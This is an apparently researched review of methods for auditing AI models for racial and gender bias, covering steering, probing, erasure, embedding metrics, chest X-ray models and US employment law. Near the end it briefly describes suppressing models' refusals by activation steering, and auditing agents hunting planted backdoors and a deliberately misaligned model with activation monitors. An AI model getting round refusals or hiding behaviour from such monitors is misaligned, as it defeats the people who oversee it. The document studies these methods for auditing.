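Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England found almost no sign of bias in Gemma's mortgage decisions. The 22 discordant pairs, in which the decision differed by group, split almost evenly between the groups. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.83, meaning that an unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven 83% of the time. The approval margins also matched, so the model was not approving one group more narrowly than the other.

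In 100 randomly drawn pairs of applications, Gemma approved 32 with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. Steering the 32 White-name approvals by 40 times the racial difference in the middle layers reversed nearly all of them, but steering denied applications in either direction rarely produced an approval. Tripathy and Buckmann call this a latent bias that works in one direction, and they infer that training taught the model to suppress it.

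The racial difference grew across the layers and then collapsed in the last one. Steering in late layers had little effect, but the vectors from layers 40 to 46 often worked better at layer 24 than that layer's own vector. The one from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials at a multiplier of only 10. The researchers conclude that the model keeps strengthening a signal relevant to the decision, learns to ignore it, and finally flattens it as a safeguard.

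Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also treated the matched applications alike while their internal differences grew. In Qwen, steering worked best in later layers and on applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama, steering did not reliably change decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half, a sign that the model was no longer doing the task properly.

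The researchers found no feature with a recognizable racial meaning in their sparse autoencoders, perhaps because race is spread across many features or because the autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

### Would any large push have caused denials?

Gemma's average racial difference at layer 24 is about 1% of the size of its activations, so multiplying it by 40 gives a push about 40% as large as the activations themselves. A push that size might damage the computation whatever its direction. There are several reasons to take this possibility seriously:

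- Gemma denied about 73% of applications to begin with, so a disrupted model might simply fall back on denial.
- The researchers blocked every answer except A and B. A model that would otherwise have produced nonsense still had to approve or deny.
- Gemma 3 models seem unusually easy to disrupt. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the race and gender directions to zero left these models unable to give valid answers, although the same edit worked on Gemma 2 and Mistral.

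As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann built comparison vectors from pairs of names belonging to the same racial group. These turned far fewer approvals into denials, but they were also much shorter, and the paper does not describe lengthening them to match. The placebo therefore changed both the direction and the size of the push, so the test doesn't show that a racial push is more powerful than another push of the same length. The difference in length does support the claim that Gemma encodes a consistent difference between the racial groups. If names from one group fall into the two halves of the pairs at random, their differences mostly cancel in the average, which leaves a short vector.

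The late-layer vectors have the opposite problem. They were longer than layer 24's own vector, and the researchers do not report shortening them, so they could have worked better just because of their length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the racial difference has a length of 100 at layer 24 and 1,200 at a late layer. Multiplying the layer 24 difference by 40 gives a push of 4,000, while multiplying the late-layer difference by 10 gives a push of 12,000, which is three times as large.

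The growth across layers is less striking relative to the size of the activations, since the difference was about 1% of that size at both layer 24 and layer 46. Rescaling may explain the drop in the last layer. Language models usually rescale their activations just before computing an answer, which shrinks every difference, so the racial difference would have dropped automatically if the last measurement came after that step. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two sets of activations and ignores their size, dipped slightly in the last layer. It should have risen if the model were removing the racial difference there, because the two halves of each pair would have become more alike.

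The best evidence against simple disruption is that the direction of the push seems to matter. Pushes toward the White average and the Black average are exactly the same size, so if pushing approved Black-name applications toward the White average had also caused mass denials, disruption would be the likely explanation. The paper's account of this case is ambiguous because it appears to describe denied Black-name applications twice. But it also states that steering in Gemma was most effective on approved White-name applications, which implies that approved Black-name applications changed less often.

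The researchers could resolve the question with a few more tests. They could add random vectors of the same length at layer 24, and lengthen the placebo vectors to match the racial one. They could also swap the letters so that B means approve, to see whether the vectors push the model toward denial or merely toward the letter B.

The evidence still supports the findings that Gemma encodes a consistent difference between Black-associated and White-associated names, and that steering the model very strongly along this difference turns approvals into denials. There is much weaker support for the claim that the model actively amplifies and then suppresses a racial signal. The steering also doesn't reveal a hidden effect on the applicants in the test, since the matched pairs already show that simply changing the name has almost no effect on decisions.

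In ordinary use, the mortgage model looks close to *encoded but unused*, but the steering also makes it a candidate for *latent dependence*. Tripathy and Buckmann found that altered instructions or a little further training could make Gemma deny more applicants with Black-associated names. They designed both tests to produce a gap, so the results don't show how often one would arise by accident.

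### Four kinds of decision, tested by steering

Cyberey and colleagues kept their pushes within the range of gender or racial association that a model shows when reading ordinary sentences, which makes gross disruption less likely. They applied their six-step audit to four tasks:

- **Credit:** rate 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad risks.
- **Admissions:** decide whether a university should admit an applicant, given grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name.
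- **Medicine:** answer multiple-choice questions from medical exams about patients whose sex or ethnicity varies.
- **Criminal trials:** convict or acquit a defendant, or choose between life imprisonment and death, when the only evidence is something the defendant said. Half of the statements were in African American Language and half in White Mainstream English.

The researchers tested three general models on every task and, where relevant, a model specialized in law, finance or medicine. They compared the steering results with those from black-box tests that changed the words in the prompt.

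In admissions and medicine, most models showed group differences of less than 1% in both kinds of test. This is reassuring about the method, because it shows that steering doesn't always find bias.

The results for credit were different. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, Llama-3.1-8B gave "bad" ratings to men and women at nearly the same rate. Steering the model toward the feminine end made "bad" ratings clearly less likely, so its internal dependence on gender favored women. To test whether this dependence could affect ratings of real files, the researchers replaced the stated gender with first names and used US birth records to measure how strongly each name is associated with girls or boys.

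| Model | Steering, two versions of the gender vector | Gender stated in the prompt | Only the most strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | −5.11 and −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| **Ministral-8B** | −2.36 and −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| **Fin-Llama3** | −3.66 and −2.15 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

The estimates are in percentage points, and a negative number means that the model gave women fewer "bad" ratings. For the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, all these estimates were between −0.9 and −1.8. The results with names had the same direction as the steering results in every model, including Fin-Llama3, where the result with stated gender had the opposite direction.

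The effect sizes are harder to compare. The steering figures are changes per unit of $\lambda$, and the scale runs two units from its masculine end to its feminine end, so the full change for Llama would be about 10 points. The result with names also depends heavily on which names the auditor picks. When the researchers added names for which up to a tenth of bearers are of the other sex, Llama's gap fell from 4.26 points to 1.26, a large drop for a small change in how gendered the names are. Names that belong exclusively to one sex may also differ in other ways, such as how old or foreign they sound.

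Still, this is good evidence that the internal audit found something real. It's also evidence that an auditor with only black-box access could have found it by using names. Loan files normally contain names, so for many lenders this would be ordinary dependence that a poor test had missed. It would be *latent* only for a lender that removes names. It's unclear from the study whether the dependence makes decisions more accurate. Feminine names lowered the rate of "bad" ratings both for applicants classed in the data as good risks, which would correct some errors, and for those classed as bad risks, which would introduce others.

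### When steering and behavior disagree

The trial results are much harder to interpret. Steering toward the Black end of the race vector made all four models more likely to convict. Convictions rose most in Saul-7B, the legal model, by 19.66 points per unit. But they rose by only 4.62 points in the same model when the researchers used a second race vector, built from texts by people writing as themselves or as members of another race. The researchers attribute some of the difference to the vectors coming from different layers.

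When the researchers changed the prompt instead, three of the four models convicted speakers of African American Language slightly less often than speakers of White Mainstream English. The fourth, Saul-7B, convicted them more often, by 2.91 points. When the prompt stated the defendant's race outright, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points. So for three models, no change to the text reproduced the bias that steering had indicated.

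Cyberey and colleagues treat the disagreement between the two black-box tests as a sign that black-box methods are unreliable, and note that their own two vectors always agreed on the direction. But that agreement is reassuring only if both vectors measure race, since two vectors with the same flaw could also agree.

One explanation is *offsetting dependence*, in which the models associate something about Black speakers with guilt but also compensate when they detect that a defendant is Black. Another is that the vectors contain something besides race, such as informality or hostility, that makes conviction more likely. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. An auditor who relied on the steering score alone would have predicted the wrong direction for most of these models.

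Cyberey and colleagues checked whether steering disturbed the models' use of other information. In the credit task, steering changed the share of variation due to each of the five most influential features, such as credit history and length of employment, by at most 0.01. Stating gender changed these shares by up to 0.02, and adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

This check would detect a vector that scrambled an applicant's credit history, but not one that made the model more lenient toward everyone. If steering lowered every applicant's risk score by five points, each feature would still account for the same share of the variation in scores. The paper reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the sensitivity was specific to gender or race.

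### Hiring gaps that appear under realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks exposed the problem without steering a model. They gave models real résumés for information technology jobs, varied the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With a simple prompt, the four open models they tested had racial gaps of less than 2%. When the researchers added text from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11% in favor of Black candidates.

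Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6% to 9% when given the same text. Asking for a short explanation before the answer made these gaps disappear, but an instruction to accept only the best candidates brought them back. Gaps of a similar size remained after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

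To find out whether internal race and gender information was producing the gaps, they edited the activations of the open models. Erasure can be too disruptive if it sets a direction to zero, because zero may be far from any value the model normally uses. Their edit moves each activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u \rangle - b\right)u$$

Here $v$ is the activation vector, $u$ is the direction that separates the groups, and $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along that direction. The constant $b$ is the midpoint of the two groups' averages. After the edit, every candidate has the same value along $u$. The researchers applied the edit to race and gender together, at every layer and every token.

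The gaps nearly vanished, both in this test and in a separate one that signaled race through membership in a college's alumni network. The researchers had found the directions using short artificial scenarios in which names or explicit statements indicated the person's demographic group. That the edit also worked on college affiliations suggests that the models convert different clues into some of the same internal information, which an auditor investigating proxies would want to know.

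But the edit had side effects. The table shows how many candidates each model accepted under the realistic prompts and how its score changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Accepted before the edit | Accepted after the edit | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2 27B** | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| **Gemma-3 27B** | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| **Mistral Small 24B** | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
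| **Gemma-3 12B** | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't easily explain Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. Suppose the model had accepted 59.5% of Black candidates and 47.5% of White ones, a gap of 12 points. Raising the White rate to match the Black rate would increase overall acceptance by only 6 points. The edit probably made this model more lenient for reasons unrelated to race or gender. Gemma-2 27B provides the cleanest evidence, since the edit removed its gap and hardly changed how many candidates it accepted.

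This is the clearest case of *latent dependence* in these studies. The gap was almost absent in a simple test but appeared under conditions that an employer could easily create. Editing the relevant information removed it. The researchers could not edit the commercial models, so for those they showed only that the gap existed.

The mortgage study also used Gemma-3 12B. There, pushing the model's activations toward the Black average led to denials, but in hiring it favored Black candidates. The tasks and methods differ, so the results don't contradict each other. However, an auditor can't assume that a latent dependence found in one task has the same direction in another.

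### Stereotypes that remain after training

Developers often train a model to give less biased answers, but the training may either remove an association or only stop the model from expressing it. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) measured internal and expressed bias on the same prompts. Earlier research had found little relation between the two, but it had usually measured them with different texts.

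The researchers gave three small models sentence openings such as "My friend is a nurse," and collected 60 continuations for each profession. A larger model then classified each continuation as describing a woman, a man or neither. A profession's score is the share of all its continuations that described a woman minus the share that described a man, so it ranges from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). What the researchers call polarization is roughly how far the professions' scores are from their average, so a model that wrote "she" for every profession would have a polarization of zero.

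For the internal measurement, they derived a gender direction from pairs such as "woman" and "man" and measured how far each prompt's activations lay along it. They compared the spread of the professions along this direction with their spread along 200 random directions, a baseline that many internal audits lack. They ran the same test on sports and on topics that should have little to do with gender, such as months and diseases. Professions and sports were spread much more widely than expected by chance, but the neutral topics were not.

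They then trained the models on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. The internal spread also shrank but stayed above the random baseline. The order of the professions along the gender direction still closely matched the stereotypes the model had expressed before training.

Two results suggest that the remaining associations can still affect what the model writes. When the researchers told the trained model to describe people as someone in the 1950s would have, polarization rose to 0.39, close to its original level of 0.44. This is weak evidence of bias, because they were asking for the stereotypes of the period, which a model with some historical knowledge should be able to supply. In the other result, they did not ask for stereotypes. Training reduced polarization in short reading exercises for language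 learners from 0.28 to 0.08, but failed to reduce it in bedtime stories.

To test for a causal link, the researchers removed the gender direction from every layer. Polarization fell from 0.44 to 0.08 in the original model, and from 0.39 to 0.11 in the trained model with the 1950s instruction. The direction clearly contributes to gendered writing. But removing it might also make it harder for a model to write "he" or "she" about anyone, which would lower the score too because neutral continuations count as zero. A stricter test would check whether the edited model could still use the right pronoun when the prompt states someone's gender.

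The bedtime stories are another example of *latent dependence*, but the model isn't making a decision about anyone, so the harm would be stereotyping in general. Other studies have found similar gaps between what models encode and what they express. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) found that asking models to reason step by step balanced the behavior of some internal components but left gender bias in the activations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that some image-reading models encoded florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, but were biased in the opposite direction in their output, answering "male" when they had to choose.

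### When a refusal counts as a fair answer

A model can also score well on a fairness test by declining to answer. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, asked ten models which of ten groups was most likely to fit a description, such as "a strong job candidate." The models often refused. When the researchers used activation steering to suppress refusals, the share of questions one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered rose from 13% to 94%. In every model, the answers chose some groups significantly more often than an even split would.

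To check that the steering had not created these preferences, the researchers built the refusal vector from harmful and harmless requests that did not mention social groups, and repeated the experiment with ten versions of the vector. Steering also left most bias scores nearly unchanged on an established bias test in which the model could still decline to answer.

A bigger problem is that the questions give no reason to choose one group over another. Any answer is therefore arbitrary, and a model that has to pick will probably pick unevenly. With about 100,000 prompts per model, even a slight unevenness would be statistically significant. The study shows *latent dependence* in a narrow sense, because group labels affect the answers once refusals stop. It doesn't show that the same preferences affect how a model judges an individual applicant, whose file contains other information on which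 to base a decision.

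## Do internal measurements predict how a model will treat people?

Internal measurements sometimes predict how a model will treat people, but no common one predicts it well enough to replace testing the model's decisions. Researchers call bias measured inside a model intrinsic and bias measured in its results extrinsic, as *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) explains. They have compared the two in simple models of word meaning, in language models and in medical imaging. The two agree best when both are measured on the same task.

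### Bias in word embeddings

A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word. Developers built many applications on embeddings. Some embeddings placed "doctor" closer to "man" and "nurse" closer to "woman." Researchers who tried to remove these associations assumed that the applications would then treat people more fairly.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested that assumption. They measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which starts by calculating how much closer a word $w$ is to a set of male words $A$ than to a set of female words $B$:

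$$s(w, A, B) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w, b)$$

The test adds up this figure for one set of words, such as career words, subtracts the total for another set, such as family words, and rescales the result. A high score means the embedding associates careers with men and family with women.

The researchers raised and lowered the bias in their embeddings and trained an application on each version. One application identified whom a pronoun referred to, and the researchers tested whether it linked "she" to "farmer" as reliably as it linked "he." The others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, the WEAT score had no consistent relationship with the applications' performance gaps. On the pronoun task, the score and the gaps were moderately correlated for one type of embedding and uncorrelated for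 another.

For English hate speech, a higher WEAT score went with a larger gap in the share of hateful messages the system caught when the researchers adjusted a finished embedding, but with a smaller gap when they adjusted the text used to train it. A developer who reported only an improved WEAT score could therefore have made the application worse. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test applications directly.

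However, the two measurements often concerned different biases. A score based on words about careers and family may have little to do with how people insult women online. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, took the words for the internal measurement from the application's own test data and found moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias, but little or none with others. Mismatched measurements therefore explain only part of the earlier result.

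### A better measure, and a fix that didn't last

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested whether reducing bias in a language model's outputs also changed its internals. They trained RoBERTa to resolve pronouns and to predict people's occupations from short biographies, sometimes after altering the training data to reduce gender bias.

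Their internal measure was a probe, but they scored it by how easily it learned to recognize gender. The score, called compression, is roughly:

$$C = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_i(z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the gender of person $i$, and $p_i(z_i)$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct gender after training only on earlier people. A probe that always assigns 50% scores 1. A score of 4 means someone using the probe could record everyone's gender in a quarter of the space needed without it.

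In the pronoun task, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the models' performance gaps. CEAT, a version of WEAT for language models, accounted for 25%. But the models fell into two clusters. Those trained on data with male and female entities swapped had compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while the rest had compression of about 2 and a gap of about 7. Any measure that differed clearly between these two groups would have accounted for much of the variation. In the occupation task, compression accounted for much less, and for almost none of the variation in several measures of bias.

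The researchers also retrained only the last layer of each trained occupation model, using the original, unbalanced data. The bias score in this table is the correlation between the share of women in a profession and how much more often the model correctly identified the profession for women than for men. A score near 1 means this gap closely followed the gender balance of the professions.

| Change to the training data | Compression | Bias score | Bias score after retraining the last layer |
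|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| **Dropped examples to balance men and women** | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| **Repeated examples to balance men and women** | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| **Removed names and gendered words** | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples was easily the best fix as measured by outputs, but it barely changed compression, the internal measure, and most of the bias returned when the last layer was retrained on unbalanced data. This is evidence that an internal measure can warn of *latent dependence*. But the evidence covers only this kind of change, and retraining on unbalanced data was likely to bring back some bias in any model that still encoded gender.

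In the same experiment, an untrained RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the model trained on unaltered data. The biographies contained words such as "she," and traces of those words presumably survive even random processing. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about gender, and an auditor needs to compare the probe's score with its score on an untrained network.

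### Evidence from newer language models

Later studies mostly support the idea that matching the measurements helps. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier research had found little bias carrying over from a pre-trained language model to the tasks developers adapted it for. The paper used the same metrics before and after adapting models with prompts, and found that bias can carry over. Bouchouchi's team also found that internal and expressed stereotypes matched closely when measured on the same prompts.

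Some of the evidence is causal. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in a language model's input embeddings changed the bias in a later task. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, which could arise if a third factor, such as the training data, affected both the internals and the outputs.

Most of this research concerns text that models write, but an auditor of a lender or employer needs to know about decisions. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) makes this point in a literature review. It describes the evidence as mixed, with weak correlations in some studies of fine-tuned models and stronger ones in studies of prompting and summarization. The best comparison for decisions so far is probably the Cyberey team's steering study of credit ratings and criminal trials. Steering correctly predicted which gender would benefit in credit ratings,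 but predicted the wrong direction for race in most of the models tested on criminal trials.

A weak correlation between an internal measurement and a model's decisions has at least two explanations. The internal information may not affect behavior, or one of the measurements may be poor. *Taking a Step Back* (Van der Wal, 2026) borrows a check from psychological testing called convergent validity, under which two measures of the same thing should agree. An auditor could apply it by repeating the internal measurement with different names or texts. If the two versions disagree, neither can be expected to predict decisions.

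Outcomes that barely vary between models are also hard to predict. Many recent models show gaps of a point or two in simple name tests, and some of that is noise, so even a perfect internal measure would correlate weakly with the results. A fairer test would compare the internal measure with the gaps that appear under realistic prompts, where models differ more.

### Race in chest X-rays

Medical imaging is an unusual test because the model sees no name or address, and radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

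The researchers tried to explain how race could be predicted from an X-ray, but couldn't. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. In most cases, a ninth of the X-ray was almost as useful for predicting race as the whole image. Race was still detectable above chance when they shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels.

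*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a general-purpose X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 scans. Although the model was trained without disease labels, its features encoded more information about age, sex and race than the radiologists could identify.

Gichoya and colleagues considered this a serious risk. They had also found that the features of a model trained to detect disease could predict race, and concluded that such models might use race in their diagnoses. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues replied that this doesn't follow, because a probe trained to predict race learns its own weights for the features, and the layer that predicts disease may weight them differently.

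Suppose a model has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It predicts disease from $x_1 + x_2$, and a probe can predict race from $x_1 - x_2$. Both predictions use both features. But if $x_1$ rises by 1 and $x_2$ falls by 1, the race prediction changes by 2 and the disease prediction doesn't change. An auditor who knew only that the two tasks shared features would wrongly conclude that race affected the diagnosis.

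Glocker and colleagues also questioned how much of the difference in performance between racial groups came from the model. A model can make different errors for two groups just because their ages and illnesses differ. In one of their two datasets, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than White and Asian patients. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 33% of Black patients' scans and 41% of White patients'. When the researchers resampled the test data to even out such differences, the gaps in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear.

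### Does stronger encoding go with larger gaps?

Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that encoding demographic attributes does lead to unfair results. They trained separate models for four chest X-ray tasks, one eye disease task and one skin task. They froze each model's features, trained a new last layer to predict age, sex or race, and compared how well that layer predicted the attribute with the gaps in the original model's performance between groups. The models encoded all these attributes and performed unequally across groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* builds a test on the same idea, treating a correlation between encoding and unfairness as a sign that the model uses the attribute as a shortcut.

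A later study found almost no such link. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients at one Boston hospital. They examined 24 patient attributes and ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs, in six image models whose training data included none of these X-rays. For each attribute, they followed these steps:

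1. Measure how well a linear probe detects the attribute in the model's features.
2. Subtract the part of the features that the attribute predicts.
3. Train a new classifier to detect a finding from what remains.
4. Record how much worse it does than a classifier trained on the original features.

| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex** | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
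| **Race (Black or White)** | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| **Heart failure** | 0.774 | 0.018 |

A loss of 0.0015 is tiny. Out of 10,000 pairs of patients, one with the finding and one without, the classifier would rank about 15 fewer pairs correctly. Removing heart failure, which the probe detected less well, caused a loss twelve times as large. The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding among patients was the best predictor of the loss and explained about half of its variation.

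The gaps between racial groups were far larger, averaging 0.069 across nine models. They also didn't match how much each model lost when the researchers removed race. One of the two models that lost most had the smallest racial gap, and the model that lost least had one of the largest. Kim and colleagues found that the gaps instead varied with how common each finding was in each group.

This is strong evidence that encoding, usefulness and unequal performance are separate, but it isn't evidence that race had no effect on individual diagnoses. The test measures how much accuracy the information adds, and a model could use race in a way that helped some patients and harmed others without changing its overall accuracy. The researchers also retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could have made up for the loss with correlated features. They call their measure "dependence" but say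 it is not causal.

The removal was also incomplete. A nonlinear probe could still identify race afterward with an AUC of 0.91, higher than the linear probe had achieved before the removal. Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear removal method on five attributes and got the same ranking, with race and sex at the bottom.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues trained whole models to detect disease, which gives a model a chance to learn shortcuts involving race. Kim and colleagues used frozen models and trained only the last step. The answer probably depends on how the developer trained the system, so an auditor can't rely on a result from someone else's model.

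### How interventions can mislead

Interventions can also mislead, because they can create effects that no real applicant would experience. Suppose a model has three activations. The first represents credit strength, the second represents the group that the applicant's name suggests, and the third is zero for every real applicant. The weights are (1, 0, −1), so the model ignores the group.

An auditor takes the application with a Black-associated name and replaces only its value along a single direction with the value from the matching application with a White-associated name. To find the most important direction for group membership, the auditor tries many directions that don't change credit strength and keeps the one that raises the score most. In this model that direction is (0, 1, 1), an equal mix of the second and third activations.

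| Application | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-associated name** | (2, 1, 0) | 2 |
| **White-associated name** | (2, −1, 0) | 2 |
| **Black-associated name, patched along (0, 1, 1)** | (2, 0, −1) | 3 |

The patch raises the score by one point, although changing the name has no effect. It gives the third activation a value that it never has in practice, which switches on an otherwise idle part of the model. The auditor can detect this by patching in all of the twin's activations at once, which here would give (2, −1, 0) and remove the effect.

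Steering has a related problem, because the same change in score affects some applicants more than others. Suppose a model converts its score into a probability of approval with the logistic function $\sigma$, and steering lowers every score by 1. An applicant with a score of 0 drops from 50% to 27%, while an applicant with a score of 3 drops only from 95% to 88%. The average effect therefore depends on the share of borderline applicants in the auditor's test set. In this respect, an internal audit is at least as sensitive to the choice of test cases as a matched-pair audit.

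Some features also have more influence on outputs than others. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behavior. A feature that detects race well might have few such connections. If an auditor steered with that feature and the model's behavior didn't change, the model could still be using race through another feature.

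Different methods can also give different results for the same model. In the occupation experiment by Orgad and colleagues, removing gendered words cut compression from 4.12 to 1.70, but CEAT barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.23. An auditor who used only CEAT would have concluded that nothing had changed inside the model. Cyberey's two race vectors also gave very different estimates for the same legal model.

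### Can internal access help auditors find a hidden problem?

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested an audit method by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether auditors found it. The method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses a tool that describes activations in words. One language model turns the activations into a short text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding.

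The researchers gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The descriptions also mentioned traits that a model could infer about a user, such as gender or occupation. An auditor of a lending model might use them to discover that the model had inferred an applicant's sex from a file that never stated it, but this wouldn't show that the model's decision depended on the applicant's sex.

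Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, so they can be hard to verify. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers an alternative that auditors can check. A language model writes texts that should strongly activate a chosen direction in the model under study, and the auditor runs them through that model to see whether they do. In a test with planted backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a trigger), this method recovered what the backdoor did more often than a search through existing text did.

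Feng's method could help explain the results on criminal trials. If the texts that most strongly activate a "race" vector are angry or informal, regardless of who wrote them, the vector measures more than race.

These experiments show that internal access can help find a planted problem. But finding a backdoor or a misaligned goal is different from finding that a lending model denies one group slightly more often. A direct test would be to plant racial gaps of known sizes, some active only under certain prompts, and give only half of the auditors internal access. The test could follow Vohra and Ravikiran's check of their black-box method, which missed small planted gaps.

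Developers now expect less from these tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work and now favors research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

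Lindsey also favors continuing to develop internal measurements because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so outsiders may learn less from what a model writes. A fairness auditor who relies on a model's stated reasons for a denial has the same problem.

### What errors to expect

| Measure | How it can raise a false alarm | How it can miss a real problem |
|---|---|---|
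| **Association scores (WEAT, CEAT)** | The application never uses the association | The bias involves words outside the chosen lists |
| **Probes** | The model encodes the group but doesn't use it | The information is nonlinear and the probe is linear |
| **Sparse autoencoders and text descriptions** | A feature or description refers to the group but has no effect on the decision | The information is spread across many features |
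| **Erasure** | It also removes something legitimate, such as credit strength | Traces survive, or a retrained classifier compensates |
| **Patching** | A partial patch switches on an idle part of the model | Several components each contribute a little |
| **Steering** | The push is too large, or the vector also contains tone or dialect | Opposite effects cancel, or few test files are near the cut-off |

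How much these errors matter depends on how common discrimination is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 out of 100 lending models treat racial groups differently in practice. Probes would probably find race in all 100, so 95 of their alarms would be false. Suppose a good steering test catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 10 of the others. Most of its alarms would still be false, but an auditor could test the 14 flagged models with matched pairs under many different prompts, which would take far less work than testing all 100 that thoroughly. The auditor would miss the one discriminatory model that the steering test had cleared.

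## Can unequal processing be unlawful when the decision does not change?

Unequal processing can be unlawful under US employment law even when the decision does not change, although the applicant may win only a ruling, legal fees and an order for the employer to stop. Under some other federal laws, the applicant gets nothing unless the decision would have been different without the unequal processing.

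Suppose an employer's model scores applicants out of 100 and passes everyone who gets at least 60. The model takes off 3 points when a name is typical of Black Americans. Three women with such names apply (the numbers are invented):

| Applicant | Score | Score without the penalty | Does the penalty change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 75 | 78 | No, she passes either way |
| **Borderline** | 58 | 61 | Yes, she fails instead of passing |
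| **Weak** | 40 | 43 | No, she fails either way |

The borderline applicant can use a matched pair to show that race was a but-for cause of her rejection. The strong and weak applicants each lost three points, but the decisions on their applications did not change. Whether they have a claim depends on which law they sue under and what remedy they seek.

### Title VII's motivating-factor rule

In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an employer could avoid liability for a decision based partly on sex by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress changed this in 1991. Under the amended statute, quoted in *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), an employer violates the law if a protected attribute was "a motivating factor for any employment practice," even when other factors also played a part.

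An employer can still prove that it would have decided the same way, but that proof now limits only the remedy. The court can declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop, and make it pay the plaintiff's legal fees for that claim. It can't award damages or order the employer to hire her.

The weak applicant fits this rule best. If she proves that race was a motivating factor, the employer will answer that she would have failed with 43 points, and she will get neither money nor a job. An order to fix the model would still protect later borderline applicants.

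*Desert Palace* made such claims easier to prove. A Las Vegas casino had fired Catharina Costa, the only woman in her warehouse job, after a fight with a male coworker, whom it only suspended. The Court held that she could rely on circumstantial evidence and did not need direct evidence of bias, such as a manager's remark. Plaintiffs could therefore use audit results, which are at best circumstantial evidence of an employer's reasons.

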